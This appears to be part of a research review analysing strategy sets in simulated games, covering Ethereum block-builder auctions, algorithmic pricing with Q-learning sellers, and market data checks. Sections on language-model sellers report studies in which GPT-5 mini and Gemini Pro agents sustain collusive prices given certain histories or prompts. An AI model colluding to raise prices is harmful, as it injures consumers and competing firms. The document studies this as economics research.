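### Where the predictions differ

The table compares the three-rule game with the meta-strategy game.

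| | Truthful, adaptive or last-minute | Conservative, moderate or aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Equal builders | All adaptive, with small increases in bids | All aggressive |
| Proposer's share when builders are equal | Low | High |
| Unequal latency | Advantage encourages strategic bidding | Mostly aggressive in both groups |
| Unequal order flow | Accounts differ | Strong builders bid less and win more |

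The reversal is clearest for equal builders. For builders with unequal order flow, Wu and colleagues say their earlier work also found mild collusion and little reason to abandon it. But the abstract of the workshop paper, *To Compete or to Collude*, reports that an advantage in private order flow can lead builders to refuse collusion and dominate the market. The abstract of the conference version, *To Compete or Collude* by Thiery, Wu and colleagues, lists the questions but not the answers. The researchers may have changed their analysis between the two versions. Even so, the workshop result already pointed towards the centralisation that they later presented as a contrast with their earlier work.

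### Is the old strategy set inside the new one?

Wu and colleagues blame the earlier results on a narrow strategy set. But none of the three old rules is available in the new game, so it does not test the old equilibrium against additional strategies.

Truthful bidding comes closest, because a builder that offers its full value has λ = 1, the top of the aggressive range. But a builder in the new game can't fix λ at 1. It can only choose the aggressive class, which sets λ at random between two-thirds and 1. If truthful builders subtract a fixed profit margin, as naive builders did in 2023, the fraction of their value they offer also changes as new transactions arrive.

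The old strategy set varies when builders bid and how they react to rivals. Its last-minute builders offer nothing until near the close, and its adaptive rule depends on what rivals bid. In the new set, builders bid from the start and vary λ, the share of private value, which doesn't depend on rivals' bids.

Thiery had already described strategies outside both sets, in which λ changes during the auction. A "stealth" builder offers only the public value until the last moment and then adds its private value, so its λ jumps from 0 to almost 1. He also used "meta strategy" in another sense, for a builder that switches between rules as conditions change.

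The new game therefore never puts an aggressive builder in an auction with adaptive ones. Its result can't show whether aggressive bidding would break up the collusion, or whether it would survive if builders could react.

### An adaptive bidder among aggressive ones

The ten-bidder auction from the discussion of meta-strategies suggests what might happen. When the other nine bidders drew from the high class, the tenth earned 0.95 by doing the same and 1.36 by using the best single fraction.

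If the tenth bidder instead watches the others and tops the highest bid by a tiny amount whenever its value allows, its average profit is 3.04, more than three times what bidding a random fraction earns. It wins every auction it could win profitably and pays only slightly more than the highest rival bid. Since the other nine don't react, no other rule could do better.

Delay would reduce this advantage. The calibrated model has roughly one new transaction every 80 milliseconds, and one that arrives in the last 20 milliseconds could raise a rival's bid too late for the adaptive bidder to respond. A transaction would arrive that late in a little over a fifth of auctions. Even if the adaptive bidder lost a quarter of its profit, it would still earn about 2.3. The Ethereum model has a different distribution of values, so these numbers don't apply exactly, but they are a strong reason to doubt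 that everyone bidding aggressively would remain an equilibrium if the adaptive rule were available.

The old equilibrium also looks vulnerable, though perhaps not to the strategies in the new set. If a builder bids aggressively early, adaptive rivals have time to outbid it. A last-minute bid avoids this, but under the 2023 definition the builder then offers everything except its fixed profit margin. A builder that waited until the end and offered half of its private value might do much better if the adaptive builders' bids were still low, but neither game includes that strategy. The collusion could therefore have resulted from a narrow strategy set, as Wu and colleagues believe, even though their new set also lacks the most obvious strategy for breaking it up.

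### Other changes between the studies

In the December 2024 draft, Wu and colleagues describe the settings of the two games as similar, not identical, so differences other than the strategy set could help explain the reversed prediction. Between the 2023 game and the meta-strategy game, the number of builders fell from 12 to 10 and the average closing time moved from 12 to 13 seconds. The researchers also removed the fixed profit margin and calibrated the simulator with newer data. Any of these changes could alter the payoff from waiting or reacting. For example, a later close gives adaptive builders more time to raise their bids, which by itself would push the old prediction towards competition.

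Rerunning the three old rules in the new simulator would separate the effect of the simulator changes from that of the strategy set. It would take only 66 profiles, or 66,000 auctions at 1,000 per profile. If all builders still chose the adaptive rule and bids stayed low, the simulator changes couldn't explain the reversal.

The draft says that, with finer ranges of λ, "one would imagine" equal builders would still choose the most aggressive range available. This can't hold for very fine ranges. If the top range were 99% to 100%, a winning builder would keep at most 1% of its private value, and a builder with unusually good order flow would earn more by offering less. In the ten-bidder auction, the correct fraction of private value to bid is 0.9.

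The researchers also don't report testing individual fractions within the aggressive class. In the ten-bidder auction, choosing the best fraction raised a bidder's profit by 43%. A similar gain in the Ethereum model wouldn't overturn the prediction of high bids, but it would mean that the estimated profits, revenue and efficiency are for builders who choose fractions badly within their class.

### Bids that lose money

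No builder in the new game can bid more than its block is worth, because λ cannot exceed 1. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real builders sometimes bid above that value to protect their market share. *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market* (Yang, Nayak and Zhang, 2024) found that the builder with the most valuable block failed to win 24.9% of MEV-Boost auctions. The winner had subsidised its bid in 61.0% of those cases, or about 15% of all auctions.

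Adding fractions above 1 to the strategy set wouldn't be enough to account for subsidies. In a game with only one auction, a builder that pays more than its block is worth loses money, so builders wouldn't use the new option in equilibrium. A subsidy makes sense only if winning one auction brings more order flow in later ones. Wu and colleagues describe this feedback loop and consider it important, but their simulated auctions are independent and access to order flow stays fixed. To include subsidies, an analyst would have to simulate a series of auctions in which earlier results affect later access.

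### A nested comparison

A fair test of the effect of a broader strategy set would keep the simulator fixed and add strategies without removing any. Combining the three old rules with the three meta-strategies gives six strategies and, for ten equal builders, 3,003 profiles. At 1,000 auctions per profile, the test would require about three million auctions.

The most informative part would require simulating only eight of those profiles. The first four would be ten adaptive builders, and nine adaptive builders with one conservative, moderate or aggressive rival. The other four would be ten aggressive builders, and nine aggressive builders with one truthful, adaptive or last-minute rival.

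If one of the meta-strategies earned more against nine adaptive builders than the adaptive rule does, the old equilibrium would no longer be an equilibrium in the wider game, and the researchers' explanation would have direct support. If the adaptive rule earned more against nine aggressive builders than aggressive bidding does, the new equilibrium would fail as well. The analyst would then need to evaluate more of the 3,003 profiles to find out which strategies builders settle on. If no builder could earn more by switching alone from either outcome, both would be equilibria of the same game, and each study would have found the one its strategy set allowed.

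A more complete set would let builders combine the decisions that the two studies treated separately. A builder could choose one of the three ranges for the share it is willing to offer, and could bid that share from the start, use it as a limit while outbidding rivals, or reveal it just before the close. These nine strategies include the late, moderate bid that neither study tested. With ten builders, they would produce 43,758 profiles, but the deviation-preserving reduction described earlier would need only 1,485 if it used four players to represent the ten builders.

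## Pricing algorithms: whether collusion survives a choice of strategies

The two Ethereum studies replaced one strategy set with another. Research on pricing algorithms comes closer to testing what happens when an analyst adds strategies to the set. It began with simulated sellers that could not choose their algorithm.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two identical sellers that set prices by Q-learning, the method Wright and Wellman used to test double auctions. Each seller chose from 15 prices and saw only the last price each had charged, so its table held 3,375 estimates. The sellers began by choosing prices at random and gradually stopped experimenting. At the midpoint of the settings tested, their behaviour took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. Luo and colleagues put the figure at about 1.5 million,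 and some settings took several million.

Researchers measure the outcome with a collusion index:

index = (r − rᴺ) / (rᴹ − rᴺ)

Here r is the average profit per seller, rᴺ is the profit in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and rᴹ is the profit if the sellers set prices to maximise their joint profit. Competitive pricing scores 0% and full collusion 100%. In the standard version of this market, rᴺ is 0.22 and rᴹ is 0.34, so a profit of 0.28 scores 50%. The sellers in the 2020 study scored between 70% and 90%.

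High prices alone could mean that the sellers failed to notice that a price cut would be profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives a theory in which Q-learning firms settle on high prices because they never learn what undercutting would earn. Calvano and colleagues tested for such a failure by forcing one trained seller to cut its price for a round. The other seller cut its own price in response, and prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the seller that made it.

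These tests cover a seller's choice of price after training, but they don't show that a firm would have chosen this algorithm. At one price change every 15 minutes, 850,000 rounds of training would take 24 years. A firm might also do better with a different algorithm from its rival's. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) summarises an experiment in which a seller using a faster, neural-network version of Q-learning exploited an ordinary Q-learner instead of colluding with it. Calvano and colleagues suggested studying a game in which firms choose the learning settings and starting estimates.

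### Choosing a policy and a learning speed

Luo and colleagues built a meta-game of this kind. Each firm trains a pricing policy in advance, at no cost. Before play starts, it picks a class of trained policies and a learning rate, which sets how quickly its policy adapts to its rival. It then plays 10,000 rounds against a rival that trained separately, which is about three months at one price change every 15 minutes.

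The classes depend on two measures, both based on the discounted profit a policy earns against a particular rival, averaged over all possible starting prices. Each round's profit counts 95% as much as the previous round's, so a steady profit of r per round is worth 20r.

- Paired cooperativeness gives the values that a policy and its training partner earn against each other.
- Cooperative robustness replaces the partner with a best response to the policy and again gives both values. If there are several best responses, it uses the one that leaves the policy worst off.

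If both values stay high when the rival best-responds, even a selfish rival does best by keeping prices up. Tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move, has this property in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If only the rival's value is high, the rival is exploiting the policy. If both are low, the sellers are competing on price.

| Class | Value with training partner | Value against best response |
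|---|---|---|
| Less colluding | Bottom third | Middle third |
| Colluding | Top third | Bottom third |
| Robustly colluding | Top third | Top third |

A fourth class starts from random estimates with no training. The classes leave out many trained policies, including all those whose value when paired with their training partner ranks in the middle third.

The evaluation has five steps:

1. Train 500 pairs of Q-learners, which gives 1,000 policies, and sort them into classes.
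2. Combine the three trained classes with learning rates of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, and the random class with 0.5, to make ten meta-strategies.
3. Draw one policy for each meta-strategy, and draw again if a pairing would match a policy with itself or its training partner.
4. Simulate every pairing for 10,000 rounds from each of 100 random starting prices.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps until there are 40 sampled games.

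Each pairing of meta-strategies therefore has 4,000 runs. But they come from only 40 draws of policies, so they provide less evidence than 4,000 independent runs would.

### What the sellers choose

When both sellers have a cost of 1, both choosing colluding policies with the fastest learning rate is an equilibrium, and the index reaches about 70%. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, sellers choose these policies 49% of the time and robust policies otherwise, and the index is about 50%.

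Those figures are running averages over 100 rounds, so they describe prices after the sellers have had time to adapt. The payoffs that determine the equilibrium cover the whole game, including the early rounds when sellers often earn less. The next table gives the index over the whole game, calculated from the published average profits and rounded to the nearest five points.

| Setting | Choices in equilibrium | Index |
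|---|---|---|
| Both costs 1, pure equilibrium | Colluding | 50% |
| Both costs 1, mixed equilibrium | Robust 51%, colluding 49% | 35% |
| Both costs 1, only 3,000 rounds | Robust 83%, less colluding 17% | 20% |
| Both costs 0.8, pure equilibrium | Less colluding | 30% |
| Both costs 0.8, mixed equilibrium | Robust 53%, colluding 25%, less colluding 23% | 20% |
| Costs of 1 and 0.8 | High-cost seller: robust 76%, colluding 24%. Low-cost seller: less colluding | 25% |

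A shorter game leaves less time to adapt, which favours policies that are hard to exploit from the start. Lower costs increase the profit from full collusion, yet the sellers collude less. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a stronger incentive to undercut, since each extra sale earns more.

When costs are unequal, collusion seems to weaken but not disappear, although they say it "no longer persists". The high-cost seller earns an average of about 0.19 a round, compared with 0.17 under competition, and the low-cost seller earns about 0.36, compared with 0.31. Prices are much closer to the competitive level than to the fully collusive one.

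Luo and colleagues contrast this result with the 75.9% that Calvano and colleagues found when one seller's cost was half the other's, and suggest that letting firms choose their strategies suppresses collusion. But the sellers in Calvano's study had also trained together until their behaviour settled, while those in Luo's met strangers for 10,000 rounds. Meeting a stranger can lower the index even when costs are equal. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched their trained sellers, it fell from 85% to about 20% before recovering.

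A fairer comparison uses only the newer simulator. If both unequal sellers start from random estimates with the fast learning rate, they earn 0.28 and 0.38, a collusion index of about 70%. The low-cost seller could raise its profit to 0.41 by switching to a less colluding policy, which would cut its rival's profit to 0.17. So collusion between identical learners breaks down once firms can choose their strategies. However, if both sellers choose colluding policies with the fast learning rate, the index is only about 30% even before either seller switches. For trained policies, then, most of the drop probably comes from facing an opponent they did not train against.

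### Adding pessimistic sellers

All these sellers began with optimistic estimates of future profit. Luo and colleagues then added sellers with more pessimistic estimates, and the predicted equilibrium changed.

They rescaled each policy's table so that its highest estimate matched a chosen level. A factor f sets that level, with 1 giving the value of full collusion, 0 the value of competition, and 0.5 the midpoint. Rescaling leaves the seller's initial policy unchanged but affects how soon the seller abandons it. With future profit weighted at 0.95, the Q-learning update described earlier lowers an estimate Q whenever the round's profit is below 0.05Q, provided the best estimate in the next situation is also Q. That threshold is 0.34 for f = 1, 0.28 for f = 0.5 and 0.22 for f = 0. A seller with f = 1 therefore lowers its estimate after any profit below the full-collusion level, and soon tries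 other prices. A seller with f = 0.5 keeps its current price if it earns at least 0.28.

The new strategy set has 12 meta-strategies, which combine colluding or robust policies with three learning rates and an f of either 1 or 0.5. It leaves out the old set's less colluding and random classes, but contains every strategy that sellers used in the old equilibria with costs of 1. Removing unused strategies can't destroy an equilibrium, so if one of those equilibria fails in the new game, the cause must be either the pessimistic strategies or sampling error.

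The old equilibria do fail. In the new maximum-entropy equilibrium, sellers use only robust, pessimistic policies. They use a learning rate of 0.5 with probability 63% and 0.05 with probability 37%. Each of these two strategies is also part of a pure equilibrium. Sellers earn about 0.25, so the index over the whole game is about 25%, half its level in the old pure equilibrium.

Four of the average profits show why. Each cell gives what the seller in that row earns, and both strategies use a learning rate of 0.5.

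| | Rival colluding, optimistic | Rival robust, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding, optimistic | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Robust, pessimistic | 0.28 | 0.25 |

If both sellers start with colluding, optimistic policies, one can switch to a robust, pessimistic policy and lose no profit, to two decimal places, but its rival's profit drops from 0.28 to 0.24. The rival can then recover 0.01 by switching too, which leaves both with 0.25. As in the auction with three bidders, a negligible incentive for the first switch leads to a large change, but here both sellers end up worse off.

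Luo and colleagues also report how many points of the collusion index a seller loses by using each strategy against a rival that plays the new equilibrium mixture.

| Class and learning rate | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding, 0.5 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
| Colluding, 0.05 | 14.6 | 5.9 |
| Colluding, 0.005 | 14.7 | 11.9 |
| Robust, 0.5 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Robust, 0.05 | 7.7 | 0 |
| Robust, 0.005 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

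The old equilibrium strategy, in the top left, loses 8.9 points, but it has the highest average profit of the 12 strategies when the rival is equally likely to use any of them. A firm that tested algorithms against varied rivals might therefore choose it, even though it does badly against the rivals that the equilibrium predicts.

The new prediction also depends on its strategy set. In a separate game where every seller had an f of 0.5, the equilibrium gave 19% weight to a less collusive policy with a learning rate of 0.5, but the combined game left that strategy out. Testing it against the two new equilibrium strategies would take only two more pairings.

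Changing the learning rates also affects the result. Luo and colleagues tried rates of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for colluding and robust policies, all with optimistic estimates. The equilibrium contained only robust policies, and the index was about 40%. They conclude that collusion doesn't depend on sellers coordinating on one learning rate, which seems right. But the colluding class, which had formed the pure equilibrium, is now absent, although a seller using it would lose only two or three points. Many payoffs in these games are nearly tied, so the evidence that prices stay above the competitive level is much stronger than the evidence for an exact strategy or percentage.

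### A different learning rule

Luo and colleagues repeated the analysis with the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), which adds a bonus to prices that the seller has rarely tried. In each situation, the seller picks the price with the largest value of

average past profit + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to that situation and n is the number of times the seller has tried that price there. After 1,000 visits, a price tried ten times has a bonus of about 1.2, more than three times the profit from full collusion. The rule therefore explores a lot and needs long training.

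With costs of 1, colluding and robust UCB policies were both stable, and the index over the whole game was about 65%. But a best-responding rival could often exploit these policies. When the researchers added one Q-learner with random starting estimates, it made up 48% of the equilibrium mixture.

The same Q-learner had done badly against trained Q-learning policies, where most other strategies beat it. An analyst who dropped it after the first experiment would have missed its success against UCB sellers. A dominated strategy may stop being dominated when the analyst adds new rivals.

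### Language models as sellers

For language-model sellers, a strategy is a combination of instructions and past experience. Luo and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini one of four histories: no past play, or play against a copy of itself, a robust Q-learning policy, or tit-for-tat. They combined these with no strategic advice, advice to stay profitable against a best-responding rival, or advice to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it. They then chose six combinations to play 50-round games with four possible prices.

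The table shows the average profit of the seller in each row for three of the six.

| | Tit-for-tat history, told to predict | Robust Q-learner history, no advice | No history, no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat history, told to predict | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Robust Q-learner history, no advice | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No history, no advice | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The first two strategies make up the reported equilibria. According to these averages, the most stable arrangement is for one seller to use the first strategy and the other to use the second, which gives an index of about 75%. But each average comes from only 40 runs, and the differences between these two strategies are too small to be reliable.

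Two sellers with no history earn 0.23, close to the competitive profit. To two decimal places, neither could earn more by switching alone to any of the other five strategies, so competitive pricing may also be an equilibrium. An earlier study by Fish and colleagues found that older models colluded without a history. Luo and colleagues couldn't repeat that study because those models were no longer available.

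Most sellers stayed competitive once cooperation had broken down, but the seller given both the tit-for-tat history and the advice to predict kept trying high prices and sometimes brought its rival back to them. The result shows that collusion can be stable among these six strategies. It is weaker evidence of what firms would do, because the researchers chose which histories to supply, and both successful ones came from rivals that reward cooperation.

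### What a firm could do that these sellers cannot

In all these games, a firm chooses a class of policies and receives a random member of it, but a real firm could test many policies and keep the best one. As with the bid ranges in the earlier auctions, an analyst could measure how much this matters by holding one seller at the equilibrium mixture and trying each robust policy against it.

Each firm also knows its rival's costs, although real firms often have to guess. A firm that can't tell whether its rival is efficient might prefer a robust policy, but Luo and colleagues leave games with uncertain costs to future work.

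The games have only two sellers. In the original Q-learning study, where all sellers used the same algorithm, the index fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. Simulating four sellers with ten meta-strategies would require 715 profiles instead of 55, which is still manageable.

### Choosing the settings from scratch

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) let two firms selling identical goods choose the settings of a Q-learning algorithm, but not a trained policy. Each firm picks one of ten values for each of three settings: the learning rate, the share of prices it sets at random, and the weight it puts on future profit. Each firm therefore has 1,000 strategies, and the researchers simulated all one million pairs 40 times each. Each simulation runs for 40,000 rounds, and profits made while learning count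 in full.

In the game's only equilibrium, both firms use a learning rate of 0.12, set a random price about 28% of the time, and put a weight of 0.22 on future profit. Prices are noisy, and profits are only slightly above the competitive level. The combinations with the highest joint profit give the two firms different settings, and they aren't equilibria. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that the steady high prices in earlier studies would require the designers to coordinate their settings.

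They also say that gradually reducing exploration, as in the 2020 study, is not a best response. But all 1,000 of their strategies have a fixed exploration rate, so the game doesn't test this. A seller that still sets a random price 28% of the time in its last 10,000 rounds might do better by experimenting early and then stopping. Running a few sellers that do this against the equilibrium strategy would show whether switching raises profit.

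This study and the one by Luo and colleagues reach different conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about when learning costs money. If firms can train policies offline for free, the strategy set includes policies that can already collude, and some collusion survives. If firms must learn in the market, they pay for all the experimentation that collusion seems to require. Which assumption is more realistic depends on how well offline training carries over to a real market. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which collusion broke down when policies moved from training to the market. It also notes that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

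Faster algorithms could make learning in the market more practical. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used soft actor-critic, whose neural networks treat nearby prices as similar instead of learning about each one separately. Pairs of sellers could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly price changes. But the average profit gain (the same measure as the collusion index) was only about 30%, less than the 40% that completely random pricing would give.

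Frick also forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, as in the 2020 study. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. When it paid, the gain was at most about 1% and usually hundredths of a percent. He describes the cases where the cut didn't pay as mutual best responses, but testing one cut can't establish that, because a longer or smaller one might pay. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) uses a stricter test for Q-learning sellers, calculating the exact best response to each trained partner.

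Both of Frick's sellers use soft actor-critic, so even an exact best response wouldn't show whether a firm would prefer that algorithm to Q-learning or to a simple undercutting rule. However, his results weaken the objection that collusion always takes too long to matter.

### When the alternative is to compete

In quantity competition, firms choose how much to produce, and their total output determines the price. Two studies of language models in this setting suggest that a firm may have little reason to abandon collusion, at least if its alternative strategies are limited.

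Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had language models choose production and investment. When models faced each other, they produced less than in the Nash equilibrium, and prices sometimes reached twice the equilibrium level, though the abstract says 200% above it, which would be three times. When a model faced a program that always chose its best response to recent market results, the market moved to the Nash equilibrium.

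These results imply a meta-game in which each firm chooses either the language model or the best-response program. If both choose the model, they generally earn more than the Nash profit. If one firm then switched to the program, both would eventually return to the Nash profit, so switching would not raise its long-run profit. That may be why Deshpande and Jacobson propose that regulators require the largest firms to use best-response strategies. In their simulations, restricting only the top few firms was enough to restore Nash prices.

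In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that the outcome depended heavily on the agents' instructions. They tested Google's Gemini Pro in quantity competition and in a game where agents bid for shares of a resource. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round reached the Nash equilibrium. In the resource game, agents told about future rounds, the benefits of cooperation, and how to reward or punish their rival moved close to the best joint outcome.

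In the Nash equilibrium of the two-agent version, each agent bids 0.5 and earns 0.5 a round. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9 a round, or 9.0 over ten rounds. An agent that raised its bid to 0.35 in the first round would earn 1.2 in that round, but if its rival then bid 0.5 for the rest of the game, the agent's total would be at most 5.7. A user choosing only between the one-round and cooperative prompts could therefore have good reason to keep the cooperative one.

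A third prompt could tell the agent to cooperate for nine rounds and bid 0.35 in the last. Against a cooperative rival, that agent would earn 9.3, so two cooperative prompts would no longer be an equilibrium. Some agents may stop cooperating near the end without the extra prompt, since Yao and colleagues found that their agents put less weight on cooperation as the final round approached.

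## Comparing predictions with what markets did

A simulation can match a real market in four different ways, and they provide very different amounts of evidence for its predicted equilibrium.

| Check | Question | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Does the simulator reproduce the data that the analyst used to set it? | The settings suit that sample |
| Held-back data | Does it reproduce other records from the same market? | The settings apply beyond that sample |
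| Behaviour | Do real traders act as the equilibrium predicts? | The equilibrium is a plausible description of this market |
| Change | Does the model predict what happens after the rules, firms or technology change? | The model captures how traders respond, at least to that change |

The checks on fit and held-back data mainly test the simulator. An analyst can model customer arrivals exactly and still leave out the strategy that most traders would choose.

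The behaviour check tests the strategy set only weakly. Suppose the two bread shops from the first example both charge the high price in real life. This matches a game in which the high price is the only strategy, and also a game in which shops can promise to match any lower price. We would have to observe a change to tell which game is the better explanation. If the town banned price-matching promises, the one-strategy game would predict no effect, while the price-matching game would predict that each shop's profit falls from 10 to 6.

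### Who has built Ethereum's blocks

Ethereum's block auctions suit these checks because anyone can see who won. *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (Öz, Sui and colleagues, 2024) covers about 1.19 million blocks, and *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers the two years to August 2025. More recent figures come from *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?* (Pahari and Canidio, 2025), *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026), and Rated's live tracker, *PBS Landscape*.

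| Date | Builders | Share of blocks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Largest single builder | 20% or less | Zhang and colleagues |
| October 2023 to March 2024 | Beaverbuild, rsync and Titan | About 80% | Öz and colleagues |
| September 2024 | Titan and Beaverbuild | 87.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| April 2025 | Titan and Beaverbuild | Over 90% | Wu and colleagues |
| November 2025 | Top three | Over 90%, with Titan at about 50% | Pahari and Canidio |
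| May 2026 | Titan | About 50% | Sarenche and Liu |
| Live snapshot, undated | Titan, BuilderNet and Quasar | 50.6%, 29.9% and 15.5% | Rated |

BuilderNet is a joint project of Beaverbuild and Flashbots, the organisation that introduced MEV-Boost. The live snapshot covers about 7,050 blocks, or roughly one day.

When Wu and colleagues collected their calibration data, from July to September 2024, the market was already far more concentrated than the meta-strategy model allows. If two builders have 87.7% of blocks between them, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index is at least 3,846. The shares in Rated's snapshot give about 3,700. The index can't exceed 2,000 in the games with two groups of five equal builders. No choice of bidding strategies could close this gap, because the model has no setting with just one or two unusually strong builders.

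### Margins, bids and speed

Wu and colleagues predicted that builders with better access to private order flow would win more often while bidding a smaller part of their blocks' value. Market records are consistent with the direction of this prediction. Öz and colleagues found that, among the top ten builders, those with larger market shares tended to have higher profit margins. *Private Order Flows and Builder Bidding Dynamics* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares bids with block values across 100,000 blocks from early 2024. It reports that the top three builders bid 26.87% lower than the others and still won more than 95% of auctions.

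But the researchers already knew about the pattern when they built the game that explains it, so this was not a forecast. The meta-strategy paper cites the earlier findings by Öz and colleagues, and Thomas Thiery co-wrote both papers.

The model matches the size of the effect less well. In the model, a builder that wins with a conservative bid keeps 46% to 69% of its block's value, while the highest average margin that Wang, Huang and colleagues found was 27.66%. According to Greenfield, an investment firm, builders have kept about $400 million since the start of 2024 and validators have received $1.36 billion, which puts the builders' share at about 23%. In many weeks of 2026 their share rose above 26%. Even these figures are upper limits, since some builders pay refunds to the traders and applications that send them transactions. Greenfield has a financial interest in the market through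 its investment in Titan's parent company, as Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026) disclose in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I*.

Some builders could be far more profitable than the market-wide average, but none of these figures is evidence that leading builders usually bid as low as the conservative class.

The prediction that latency alone does little to centralise the market is harder to test. Titan and Beaverbuild had both fast connections and good order flow, so their success doesn't show which advantage mattered, and Wu and colleagues only simulated the two separately. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, an analysis on the Flashbots forum, reports that bidding became much faster over two years and that builders put growing effort into reducing latency. This is consistent with the model, because a builder may need to match its rivals' speed to avoid losing auctions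 even if speed alone doesn't make it dominant.

### Measuring order flow from the winners

Wu and colleagues used winning blocks to estimate builders' access to private order flow, and their model then predicted that builders with better access win. The record of who won can't independently confirm that prediction, because they had already used that record to estimate access.

This method can also underestimate the differences between builders. Suppose one valuable private transaction appears in each auction. Builder A receives it 60% of the time and builder B 20% of the time, independently. The more valuable block wins, and a coin toss settles ties. A then wins 70% of auctions, and 77% of its winning blocks contain the valuable transaction. B wins the other 30%, and 47% of its winning blocks contain it. A has three times as much access as B, but the estimate from winning blocks is only 1.65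 times as much.

Zhang and colleagues correct for a related problem, which is that a large builder receives much of every order flow simply because it wins so often. For each flow, they compare the way its payments are divided among builders with the way the whole market is divided:

D = Σ p ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of the flow's payments that goes to a given builder, q is that builder's market share, and the sum runs over all builders. If a flow pays only one builder and that builder has half the market, D is 0.69. If the builder has 5% of the market, D is 3.0, which is much stronger evidence of a special relationship. Zhang and colleagues weight D by the flow's total payments, so that a few small transactions can't produce a high score by chance. They identified 75 exclusive flows, which supplied about 71% of builders' trading-related revenue. This is a better measure of exclusivity,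 but it still covers only transactions that reached the blockchain.

### What the losing blocks contained

Pahari and Canidio's data avoids much of this problem. A relay called Agnostic gave them every block that builders submitted to it during eight minutes on December 3, 2024, including the losing blocks. They called a transaction exclusive if it appeared in only one builder's blocks and never in the public queue. The table covers the transactions in their sample that eventually reached the blockchain.

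| Type | Transactions | Fees (ETH) |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 4,124 | 0.74 |
| Private, but available to several builders | 810 | 1.66 |
| Exclusive to one builder | 642 | 12.27 |

Exclusive transactions therefore paid 84% of the fees. The figure is still 77.2% if near-duplicates that a sender gave to several builders count as shared.

These blocks date from ten weeks after the calibration period, so they can serve as held-out data. Dividing the totals by the 38 blocks added to the chain in that time gives about 109 public transactions per block, worth 0.00018 ETH each. The simulator's figures are close, at 105 per block, worth 0.00019 ETH each.

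Private and exclusive transactions, however, paid about 0.37 ETH per block, roughly eight times the amount implied by the simulator's settings. Public transactions made up 5% of the value instead of the 31% implied by those settings. Eight minutes of data is far too little to establish a new average, but other records also suggest that the public share varies a lot. Wang, Huang and colleagues put private order flow at 54.59% of block value in early 2024, which leaves about 45% for public transactions.

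The share of value that comes from public transactions affects how an analyst would classify real bids. Greenfield's totals imply that builders paid validators about 77% of the value. That payment is on the boundary between moderate and aggressive bidding if the public share is 31%. It would be clearly aggressive if the share were 5%, because the aggressive class would then run from 68% to 100%.

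The losing blocks also provide evidence about how much builders' order flow overlaps. In Wu and colleagues' model, each builder has its own probability of receiving a given private transaction, averaging 65%. If ten builders received transactions independently at that rate, only about 1 in 2,000 private transactions would reach exactly one of them. Even if every builder had the model's lowest probability, 30%, only about 12% would. In Pahari and Canidio's sample, 44% of the non-public transactions that reached the blockchain were exclusive, and these accounted for 88% of non-public fees.

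The simulator may instead draw each builder's private transactions separately, which could explain the low bids by builders with full access. Every simulated private transaction would then be exclusive, which would be closer to the recorded market.

Most exclusive transactions don't seem to come from senders that deal with only one builder. When Pahari and Canidio grouped transactions by the smart contract they called, such senders accounted for about 7% of the exclusive value that reached the blockchain. Grouping by the address that sent the transaction instead raises the figure to 49%. Pahari and Canidio reasonably prefer grouping by contract because one trading firm may use many addresses, but the true figure could lie between the two.

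The sample has other limits. Agnostic handled about 5% of the relay market and received few of Beaverbuild's blocks. Some apparently exclusive transactions may also have been available to Beaverbuild, but most of Beaverbuild's own exclusive transactions are missing. If all the unidentified transactions in winning blocks were exclusive, the exclusive share of fees would rise to 87%. The finding that most of the value was exclusive therefore looks solid for those eight minutes, and several weeks of similar data would show whether it holds more generally.

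### BuilderNet as a later change

BuilderNet could have been a test of whether the model predicts the effects of change. Coin Metrics' *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* links Beaverbuild's decline to its partnership with BuilderNet, which shares transactions among builders. By December 2025, BuilderNet had absorbed Beaverbuild's market share, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues mentioned BuilderNet but made no forecast, calling its long-term effect unclear. Judging by their model, win rates should become more equal and proposers should receive more of each block's value if sharing gave weaker builders much better order flow, but little should change if BuilderNet mostly took over Beaverbuild's position.

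The top two builders' share has fallen from over 90% to about 80%, but the top three still have 96%, and builders have kept a larger part of the value in 2026. This looks more like one large builder replacing another than a move towards equality. These changes don't count for or against the model because nobody stated in advance how much order flow BuilderNet's members would gain.

Zhang and colleagues found another change that the model may not explain. While Titan and Beaverbuild were becoming dominant, their market shares rose and fell with their revenue from exclusive flows. Once they dominated the market, this relationship disappeared. Zhang and colleagues conclude that established builders no longer need a steady income from exclusive flows to keep their position. They may be right, but a correlation also weakens when market shares hardly move.

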